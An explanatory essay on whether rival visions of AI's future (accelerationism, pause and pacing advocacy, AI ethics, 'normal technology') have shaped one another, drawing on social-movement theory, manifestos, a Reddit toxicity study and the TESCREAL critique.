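# Whether rival visions of AI's future shape each other

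## The rival visions, and what it means for one to shape another

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), invest in it or campaign about it disagree over how fast to develop it. Some want the most capable systems as soon as engineers can make them. Others want governments to stop the work, either for a while or until somebody knows how to do it safely. Many hold other views. The disagreement predates ChatGPT, but the chatbot's release in November 2022 spread it from specialist forums to newspapers, legislatures and election campaigns. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Whether the rival visions have changed one another is harder to establish than it looks. The answer matters in practice because a campaigner who expects her warnings to strengthen her opponents will campaign differently from one who thinks her opponents will follow their financial interests whatever she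 says.

### The camps

A camp, in what follows, is the people and organisations that promote one vision of AI's future.

The acceleration camp wants companies to develop and deploy advanced AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits, mainly because of how the technology could help people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that AI "can save lives — if we let it" (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). If he is right, delay means that people die who could have been saved, and anyone who asks for delay should have to justify it.

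Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, reaches the same conclusion through physics. Its name parodies effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning and that funds much of the work on AI risk. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the pseudonymous Beff Jezos reasons that life and intelligence arose because matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that markets continue the process by trying many things and keeping what works. On this view, regulators have only crude models of a system too complex to predict, so they mostly reduce the variety on which the process depends. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, sympathisers see the movement as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Many accelerationists don't rely on the physics argument. Jensen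 Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised AI companies in September 2026 to "run as fast as you can" and to stop if a product seems out of control. He thinks market forces already keep the companies in check, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* (2026), and sees little need for new laws.

A pause is a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, for a fixed time or until developers meet set conditions. The best-known request for one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that it drew more than 30,000 signatories. Advocates now ask for more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,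 Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the position of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development to halt as soon as possible. The halt would give negotiators time to seek an international slowdown and show China that the offer is serious. The group would want development to resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do today.

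Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) explains that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes careful people can build it safely.

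Amodei and Lifland both count as safety advocates, people who campaign for limits on AI because they fear catastrophe or loss of human control. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent, could reduce it greatly. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that a slowdown in the United States therefore requires an international deal.

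People in AI ethics start with the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring and lending decisions, mistreatment of workers and environmental damage. They trace these harms to inequalities that the technology reflects and amplifies, and they hold developers responsible for what they build. AI ethics researchers criticised the 2023 letter for focusing on speculative risks while the industry was already hurting people. Bristow and colleagues think the dispute is rooted in a disagreement about probability. Safety advocates generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while their critics in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety advocates weigh the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics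 give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both groups doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the last of these visions in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because methods are invented, turned into products and adopted by organisations at different speeds. They think superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, is an incoherent idea in its usual form. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and that such measures would do real damage if AI turns out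 to be normal. Their view is not a compromise between hope and fear, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from Lifland's group.

### How many sides there are

Other observers have divided the field differently. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and colleagues identified four narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in a 2024 article for *Nature Human Behaviour*. The Hertie School's *Understanding the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024) summarises them:

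- The existential risk narrative warns of future systems beyond human control, and possibly of human extinction.
- The effective accelerationist narrative favours rapid development, on the ground that the benefits outweigh risks its supporters consider minimal.
- The narrative of real, immediate societal risks puts deepfakes, environmental costs and unequal access to technology ahead of speculation about the long term.
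- The balanced risks narrative calls for governance that deals with existential and immediate risks together.

Gilardi and his co-authors suspect that commercial, political, social or normative interests may lie behind any of these narratives, and they ask for independent research into where they come from.

By September 2026 the news agency AFP had a different list. Its guide to the dispute, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried, lists doomers, accelerationists and a "cautious middle" of big companies such as Google and Microsoft. ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may destroy humanity.) AFP puts Amodei among the doomers, although he rejects a pause and sells some of the most capable models. The guide leaves out AI ethics. In 2023 Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* had already included motives in its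 account, among them revenue and national security.

How an observer groups the visions can decide in advance whether they seem to shape each other. Someone who sees only two camps will read nearly every change in one as a reply to the other, because there is no third camp it could be replying to. People's opinions also don't fit the camps as neatly as the labels suggest. Bristow and colleagues list questions that cut across them, such as whether openly released models are dangerous, or whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for the process that bundles such opinions into mutually exclusive groups. Where sorting is weak, more people can act as "surprising validators", who vouch for an idea usually associated with the other side.

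### What would count as influence

One camp can influence the content of another's vision, meaning what it claims, fears and promises, and it can influence the other's strategy, meaning whom it recruits, funds and attacks. Each kind of influence needs its own evidence. The Standard's guide reports that Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that support pro-AI lawmakers, and that Anthropic now leads an effort to match their spending. That looks like influence on strategy, but it doesn't show whether anyone on either side has changed their mind about AI.

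Influence on content often appears first in a camp's frames. A frame is a simple account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do. One example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories present the problem as automated AI research that may push capabilities beyond anyone's understanding or control. They blame competitive pressure, which affects every company and country, so they accuse nobody in particular. They call for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz admired the drafting, especially the decision to distinguish "pacing" from older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". People could sign without agreeing that it was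 time to slow down.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Donald Trump, framed the matter differently that September, when several company heads said they wanted a slower pace. Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac (2026) report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sacks questioned the companies' motives and told them they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His framing blames the labs and offers a remedy that requires no law.

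A countermovement is a movement that organises to oppose the aims of an existing one, rather than merely disagreeing with it. E/acc is an obvious candidate, given its name. Nvidia is a weaker one, since it would want to sell chips even if there were no safety advocates.

### Telling a reply from a coincidence

When two camps change at about the same time and in related ways, one may have responded to the other. An outside event or interest may instead have been a common cause of both changes. Or the camps may have grown from the same source and shared the trait from the start.

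People can easily miss a shared origin when the parties quarrel loudly, or assume one that never existed. In 2023 journalists were asking about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and a critic from the present-harms side objected to the word in a commentary excerpted as OODA Loop's *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023). A schism divides something that was once whole, and the critic denied that the two fields had ever been one.

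Three tests help sort the possibilities: which change came first, whether the text names the rival, and whether the change would have happened without the rival.

The order of events is most useful for ruling out influence, since a reply cannot come before the thing it answers. But a later change isn't necessarily a reply, because two camps can react to the same event at different speeds.

A writer who names a rival had that rival in mind, but the rival may not have changed the argument. Jezos's notes contrast e/acc with "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), but most of the text is about thermodynamics and markets and would hold up without that phrase. Checking for named rivals can also miss real influence, since people borrow from opponents without saying so.

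The most important question is whether the change would have happened without the rival, but nobody can observe that directly. Researchers must rely on comparisons with a country where the rival is weak, with a period before it organised, or between people in an experiment where only some read the rival's message.

In an invented case, an American acceleration group called Forward publishes a pamphlet on 3 March warning that China will win if the United States slows down. On 17 March a pause group called Halt, which has never mentioned China before, publishes a plan for a treaty with Beijing. The plan quotes Forward's pamphlet and rebuts it over two pages. Because Forward published first and Halt names Forward, the plan looks like a reply.

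Then a researcher notices that on 1 March a Chinese company released a model as good as the best American one, which gave each group a reason to start talking about China regardless of the other. For comparison, she looks at Halt's sister group in Norway, where (in this story) nobody lobbies for acceleration. The Norwegians also took up China in March and proposed a treaty, but their plan has no rebuttal and no promise that a treaty would protect America's lead. So Halt probably took up China and proposed a treaty because of the Chinese model, and added the rebuttal because of Forward. The reason for the promise is less certain, because Halt might have offered it to any American audience, even without Forward.

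The researcher also learns that the founders of Forward and Halt once attended the same seminar, where the teacher described AI as a contest between great powers. That may be why both saw the Chinese release as the work of a national rival, while others saw it as a cheaper product. In April Halt hires two retired generals to lobby the senators Forward funds. Because this is a change of strategy, she has to run the tests again.

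### Three positions

There are three competing accounts of what has actually happened. On the opponent account, each camp defines itself against the other and develops its arguments and tactics in response. On the shared-worldview account, accelerationists and safety advocates agree that AI will be immensely powerful, and their quarrel crowds out everyone who doubts that or worries about something else. On the outside-causes account, both camps change because of new AI capabilities, money and party politics, and would have changed in much the same way without each other.

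Critics who think the rival visions share a worldview stress different things. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) says boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's "awesome power", while Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes the philosophies of both EA and e/acc as a thin veneer on the industry's old impulses.

The accounts differ first in what they imply about vocabulary. If camps define themselves by their opponents, they should coin new words in response to their opponents' words. If outside causes shape the camps' visions, new words should follow events, and people outside both camps should adopt them too. Someone who thinks the camps share a worldview would look instead at the words that both camps use and outsiders reject, such as "superintelligence".

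Another dispute is whether one camp's warnings or attacks backfire by strengthening the other. If the opponent account is right, they should. Critics of the shared worldview suspect a less direct effect, in which warnings of extinction also advertise AI products. If AI's capabilities and party loyalty determine what people think, neither effect should be large.

Campaign donors who are responding to a rival should give after the rival does, while donors who are protecting an interest should give when a bill threatens it, whoever is on the other side. Alliances between people who want different futures are hard to explain under the opponent account unless the allies share an enemy. They are easier to explain if party and money matter more than visions do. The shared-worldview account makes a narrower prediction, that people from AI ethics will seldom be included.

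## The case that each side defines itself by its opponent

Sociologists have studied such disputes outside AI for decades, especially the American fights over abortion, gay rights and guns. They explain how a campaign can provoke its own opposition and then change in response to it. If something similar happened with AI, the accelerationist movement exists partly because people warned against AI.

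### How a movement produces its opponents

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out the standard theory in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996). *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) quotes their observation that a countermovement shares many of its rival's concerns, presses competing claims on the state and competes for public attention. Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement to arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise. Few people will spend time fighting a movement that is making no progress, and people who feel threatened may still not act if nobody powerful will take their side.

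The abortion conflict shows how long this process can last. In 1973 the Supreme Court legalised abortion throughout the United States, which energised opponents. Staggenborg (2024) writes in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* that supporters of abortion rights then found it harder to mobilise, but attacks from the other side kept giving them something to do. When Operation Rescue blockaded clinics in the late 1980s, volunteers turned out to defend them. In 1992 the court upheld the right to abortion but allowed new restrictions, and both movements quickly claimed to have lost, because a threat brings in supporters. When the court overturned that right in 2022, the abortion rights side regained the advantage in recruiting.

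All of this concerns strategy. Each side changed its tactics and found new recruits but kept roughly the same beliefs. Comparing a movement's arguments before and after a rival appears can show whether the rival changed them too.

### Gay rights flyers before and after Anita Bryant

In 1977 the entertainer Anita Bryant founded an organisation called Save Our Children to repeal a law in Dade County, Florida, that protected people from discrimination over their sexual orientation. Voters repealed it by a wide margin, and Bryant then helped similar campaigns elsewhere. *Working Anita Bryant* (Fetner, 2001) compared 58 flyers, newsletters, press releases and other documents that gay and lesbian organisations produced from 1971 to 1976, before Bryant's campaign, with 70 from 1977 to 1981. The study recorded whether each document spoke of an inclusive "we" or set "us" against "them", whether its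 tone was educational or angry, and whether it appealed to justice and equality, to fairness in general, or to the needs of a threatened minority.

New York was a good comparison because activists there campaigned for much the same anti-discrimination bill throughout the period. In a 1971 flyer, they patiently explained that landlords and employers could legally turn gay people away, and that the bill would give gay people the protection other minorities already had. They named no particular landlord or employer. After 1977 the documents on gay rights were overwhelmingly angry. They presented gay people as a minority under attack and named the attackers, chiefly Bryant and John Briggs, a California state senator who wanted to bar gay people from teaching in public schools. Yet New York had no organised antigay movement of its own. The bill's real obstacle was a city council that didn't want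 to cast an unpopular vote.

Fetner could check whether politics in general was turning angrier, because the same movement also published material on police harassment and on the portrayal of gay people in film and television, subjects Bryant's campaign didn't dispute. The style of that material hardly changed. Activists were angry with the police both before and after 1977, and their material on the media stayed cheerful and polite. These subjects serve as a comparison, as the Norwegian sister group did in the invented case of Forward and Halt. The comparison is a little weak, since only 17 documents dealt with the police and 12 with the media, against 99 on rights.

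Internal memos make the case much stronger. The National Gay Task Force advised its member groups to exploit the publicity around Bryant, whom it called "the perfect opponent". Legislators had long asked activists to prove that anyone discriminated against gay people, and now the activists could point to her. The change of argument was therefore a deliberate response, but a limited one, because the activists still wanted the same bill for the same people.

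*Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014) applies the theory to Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where campaigners for women's equal rights face religious movements that assign men and women complementary roles. Derichs argues that each side keeps adjusting to the other while drawing on similar principles. Such rivals need not drift apart. In Morocco the two sides have sometimes worked together, and both seem to have settled on gender equity, a looser term than equality, as their goal.

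### The birth of effective accelerationism

A few pseudonymous Twitter accounts started e/acc, the best known being bayeslord and Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos). The movement's name mocks effective altruists, but it also recalls an older "accelerationism" associated mainly with the English philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that speeds itself up, that people can't steer and that they may not survive. His essay *Meltdown* (1994) opens with the Earth falling to a "technocapital singularity". In his notes of July 2022, Jezos used the same phrase for the end point of the process he wanted to speed up. Like Land, he felt no special loyalty to biological life. But he didn't present the process as a threat, and he wrote as if his readers could help it along and be glad of it.

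Effective altruism was thriving when Jezos posted his notes. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened a fund intended to give away at least $100 million within the year, much of it to reduce long-term risks. In April he had led a $580 million investment in Anthropic. But safety advocates had not gotten any laws passed, and few people outside the technology industry had heard of them.

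That makes e/acc an odd countermovement. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* argues that organised opposition to climate policy forms in reaction to government policy, which raises some people's costs and gives them a clear target. The founders of e/acc had no such policy to attack. If they were reacting to a success, it was the money and standing that effective altruists had won inside the industry. Targets appeared in 2023, with the open letter for a pause in March, a statement in May in which leading researchers and company heads named extinction as a risk of AI, and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October. The movement grew quickly that year, but so did the audience for every opinion about AI, because ChatGPT had appeared between e/acc's founding and the open letter.

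Brulle and Aronczyk cite the sociologist Richard Gale's observation that countermovements typically represent economic interests that the first movement directly challenges. In December 2023 Forbes compared voice recordings and revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the e/acc account Jezos. By then Verdon was also running Extropic, a start-up that designs hardware for AI, and a long halt to AI development would have hurt its business.

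Most people who put "e/acc" after their names did not own a chip company. Some were programmers who relied on open-source AI and feared restrictions on it. Others expected the technology to cure diseases and make them richer. A call for a pause threatened something they were looking forward to, which is an interest only in a looser sense than Gale had in mind. If the theory counts every disappointed hope as a threatened interest, it fits almost any movement.

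The e/acc movement had no significant political allies in 2022. Its first powerful supporters were investors. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added the "e/acc" label to their profiles in 2023. Support from a political party came in July 2024, two years after Jezos posted his notes, when the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Meyer and Staggenborg's theory therefore explains how the movement grew better than how it began, perhaps because a few anonymous people could start a joke about effective altruists without political help.

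Even the growth may owe less to rivalry than the theory suggests. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after dramatic events, but the gun rights groups, which had steadier revenue, kept growing for longer. E/acc was a loose group without membership dues, but the companies and investors who share its conclusions have plenty of money and could have kept the acceleration camp going even without a rivalry with effective altruists.

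### Names for the enemy

The vocabulary is better evidence that each side defines itself by its opponent. Accelerationists call their critics "decels", which is short for decelerationists and unkindly echoes "incel". They also call them "doomers", a word used in the 2000s for people who expected oil to run out. Both labels describe people by what they fear or obstruct. They also erase distinctions that matter a great deal to the critics, since a "decel" may want to ban superintelligence forever, pause development for six months, or make companies check their hiring software for bias.

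In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in an essay replying to Andreessen and e/acc. The "d" stood for "defensive", among other things. Buterin wanted people to speed up technologies that protect against attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with those that could give someone power over everyone else. He shared much of the accelerationists' optimism but borrowed their suffix to disagree with them, as one would expect if people build their positions out of their opponents' words.

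When e/acc began in 2022, the influence ran one way, from the people worried about AI to the people who made fun of them. Effective altruists had their name, literature and donors about a decade earlier, and researchers were writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines well before that.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" came out on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order. Andreessen opens by telling readers that they are being lied to about technology, and near the end he includes a section called "The Enemy". He says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He alleges that a "mass demoralization campaign" has run against technology for six decades under many names, the first of which he gives as "existential risk". Others include sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, "trust and safety", tech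 ethics, risk management and degrowth. He then adds central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, credentialed experts and Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", who wants only comfort.

Most of Andreessen's economic argument would stand without any of this, and a libertarian economist could have written it before anyone campaigned about AI. He reasons that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, lasting growth has to come from technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that markets should direct it because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Cheap energy and more intelligence would then make nearly everything else cheaper.

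Without opponents, Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" would lose its urgency and its accusation. In the short section on AI, he calls it "a form of murder" to prevent AI that could have saved people. That accusation only makes sense if somebody wants to slow AI down.

His earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, depends far more on its opponents. After describing the benefits of AI, he calls the public alarm about it a moral panic. He divides the people who raise it into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. He then tries to answer five fears, from human extinction to misuse by criminals. Most of the essay is about these people and their fears. Four months later, he treated the same opponents as part of a much larger enemy, and AI had become one subject among many.

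The manifesto's list of opponents weakens it as evidence that accelerationists define themselves against safety advocates in particular. "Existential risk" comes first, but most of the other entries are terms used by environmentalists, socially minded investors, content moderators and people in AI ethics, many of whom have little patience with talk of extinction. Some observers think accelerationists were already reacting to progressive politics. On that reading, they took safety advocates to be more of the progressives they opposed, and inverted their arguments about AI. They would still be defining themselves by an opponent, but a broader one than the name "e/acc" suggests.

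### Insults on Reddit

Manifestos come from a handful of writers, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) covers thousands of ordinary partisans. The study collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the day of ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two exist for debate between the sides, and four, such as r/ChatGPT, are large forums for talk about AI in general. The researchers discarded deleted, empty and very short posts, which left about 335,600.

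They then used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify each post as toxic or not, where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Harsh criticism of a company didn't count unless it was insulting. They also used the model to identify the main target of each toxic post. Three of the researchers had labelled 766 posts by hand as a check. In this sample, the model flagged 79% of the posts the researchers had labelled toxic, and 73% of the posts it flagged were ones they had also labelled toxic.

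In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic. In the general ones the figure was 4.4%. Some of that gap follows from the choice of communities, since a forum that people join in order to fight about AI will contain more fighting. It is more interesting to see whom they fight:

| Type of community | Share of posts that are toxic | Most common target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
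| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support or use AI (46.5%) |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The gap between the pro-AI and anti-AI rates could easily be chance, because communities on the same side differ so much from one another. In the anti-AI group, the attacks on people come from the three largest communities, while members of smaller ones such as r/clankers, named after an insult for robots, mostly abuse the machines. Even so, insults aimed at people are much more common in communities that take sides than in r/ChatGPT, where angry users mainly blame the product or the company behind it.

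Zhang and colleagues also found that posts in the conflict communities rose by 141% in March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The toxic share barely changed, staying between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April. Monthly posts grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 three years later, while the yearly toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off. New products evidently brought people into the quarrel. How nastily they behaved seems to have depended on something more stable. That could well be the presence of an enemy, though it could also be the habits of each community.

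This quarrel is largely between people who make pictures with AI and people who think that doing so is theft or isn't art, and most of them aren't arguing about a pause. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 13,613 of the 14,433 pro-AI posts that the researchers analysed, and two of the three largest anti-AI communities are r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art. r/AIDangers, whose name comes closest to the concerns of safety advocates, contributed about 3.5% of the anti-AI posts. Insults are also a poor measure of influence on ideas, because two groups can loathe each other for years without changing what they believe. Unlike Fetner's, the study doesn't compare arguments before and after the rival appeared.

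### Old ideas and new uses

Those who think outside causes matter more can object that both visions are far older than the quarrel. The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti praised speed and machines in his *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which Andreessen paraphrases. In California in the late 1980s, a group called the Extropians looked forward to longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. Fear of machines goes back at least as far. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and in 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned in a newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. If optimists and pessimists had been making these arguments for a century or more, they would presumably have made them about ChatGPT too, even if neither side had provoked the other.

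A defender of the opponent account can accept every date in that history. There are far more old ideas about technology than a movement can use at once, and its opponent influences which ones it picks up and how it alters them. Andreessen, for example, adopts Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" and names Land among the "patron saints" of his movement. Yet he insists that the machine is pro-human and works for us, which is nearly the opposite of what Land thought. Land had felt no need to reassure anyone, but Andreessen was writing in a year when prominent scientists were warning that AI might kill everybody. Andreessen also defends AI by counting the lives it would save. Marinetti, who glorified war, didn't defend fast cars that way, but counting lives is the favourite method of effective altruists.

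On the other side, Butler ended by calling for a war to the death against machines of every sort. Today's safety advocates take care to say that they want no such war and that people could keep the AI they already use. This may well be an answer to accelerationists who call them enemies of progress, but they would say the same to an audience that likes ChatGPT even if e/acc had never existed.

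## The case that the two sides share one worldview and crowd out others

Critics from AI ethics think accelerationists and safety advocates agree about most things, even though they define themselves against each other. As these critics see it, both camps expect machines far more intelligent than humans, believe these machines will decide humanity's fate, and take for granted that a technical elite should steer the machines' development. The critics also think the camps argue so loudly about speed and danger that few people listen to anyone AI already harms.

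Anyone can check whether the two camps share beliefs by reading what they have written. Testing whether they crowd out other views requires measuring attention, time or money, and that claim could be false even if the camps agreed about everything.

### Seven names for one tradition

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in a dispute over the risks of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the tradition they criticise, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

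- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to transform themselves, for example by living indefinitely or acquiring new senses.
- **Extropianism** is a libertarian version of transhumanism that relies on free markets.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superhuman intelligence to arrive soon and to break the course of history.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to people merging with machines, spreading through space and redesigning galaxies.
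- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- **Effective altruism** makes up the next two letters.
- **Longtermism** treats our effect on the distant future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres's *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in Russian Cosmism and eugenics, and argues that the race to build AGI grew out of it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

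The acronym has no letter for e/acc, and Torres explained why in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in late 2023, arguing that accelerationists and "doomers" are two variants of the same movement and that their quarrel is a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put e/acc and EA an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both.

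Much of the evidence comes from what each side hopes for. Longtermists want to maximise value, which may mean the total pleasant experience in the universe. Guillaume Verdon, who wrote the e/acc notes as Beff Jezos, wants civilisation to use as much energy as it can. In practice, both goals require settling space. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, proposed adding a level for the universe. William MacAskill, another co-founder, wrote that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good if its people are well-off enough. He also worries about technological stagnation, which Verdon calls "far more dangerous than growth".

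The biographies and public remarks of people on both sides also fit this view. In 2000, Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with the stated mission of accelerating progress towards AI. He later became the best-known advocate of a ban. When someone asked on Twitter what to call a person who is e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI used for war or surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered "doomer". Verdon named his company Extropic, after a word the Extropians had popularised, and said in an interview that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

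Torres concedes that the two sides disagree about how likely AGI is to destroy humanity and whether governments should regulate it. The case is persuasive as a history of where the leading figures got their ideas, but less so when Torres counts disagreement as further evidence of agreement. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "existential risk" as an enemy, yet Torres concludes that Andreessen worries about existential risk as much as longtermists do, because he thinks "decels" threaten the future he wants. This makes the term too broad, since it would cover anyone's fear that a plan they care about will fail.

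### Common premises and opposite policies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, the right to criticise rulers and equality before the law. The term "liberal democracy" would help the peasant understand American politics, but it would still matter which party won.

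Brennan mainly objects that Torres assumes everyone who takes part in a conversation accepts its premises. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. People can also fear AI without caring about trillions of unborn people, because anyone who expects it to kill everyone within thirty years has reason enough to fear for people alive today.

Torres's own politics are even stronger evidence that people's worldviews don't predict which policy they will support. As Brennan notes, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. A leading critic of the tradition therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that the research should stop, while Andreessen, who supposedly belongs to the same tradition as Yudkowsky, opposes any delay.

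Trust in a technical elite is the hardest to find of the three beliefs the camps supposedly share. Andreessen wants founders and investors to work without supervision, but he doesn't think anyone can plan the result. People who want a pause are asking governments to overrule the technical elite. The critics have a better case about who gets heard. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors complained that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They think executives dominate because of the power and money they already have, as executives did in the tobacco and energy industries. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause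 letter, but that doesn't make the reply wrong.

### Who gains from the quarrel

Molly White, in Citation Needed, thinks people can use either effective altruism or accelerationism to justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a job with a weapons company and reason that donating the salary will do more good than working for a charity. An accelerationist can dismiss nearly any present harm because the future benefits will be so much larger. Both groups expect AGI soon, and people who think AI may shortly cure every disease or kill everyone will spend little time on badly paid data workers, biased algorithms or the rights of artists. White considers this neglect very convenient for those who profit from AI.

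Bristow and colleagues describe several ways a company can gain from talk of extinction. Such talk suggests that the product is powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also lets executives call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. But a benefit to companies doesn't show that the talk caused the boom. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the boom and the alarm. On their account, it attracted the investment, and people then became more alarmed because companies were developing AI faster.

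The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also think talk of apocalypse distracts people, but they don't group accelerationists with safety advocates. Their essay on Schneier on Security describes three factions. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" oppose present injustices, and "warriors" talk about terrorists and competition with China, some from real concern about security and others for money. Their account of the warriors includes the investor Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate technology, which places acceleration closer to the defence industry than to longtermist philosophy.

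Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers, who point to contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. They also quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks fears about AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. Chiang regards the "paper clip maximizer", an imaginary machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paper clips, as a caricature of a start-up's business plan. Yet Schneier and Sanders add that a civilisation should be able to deal with more than one problem at a time. If it can, attention to the doomsayers' concerns need not come at the expense of the reformers'.

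### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the rival visions more systematically. They chose one text to represent each: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for fear of extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for acceleration, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critics focused on present harms. They compared the texts' visions of the future and their views of society, of the role of science and technology, and of how much power people have to change course.

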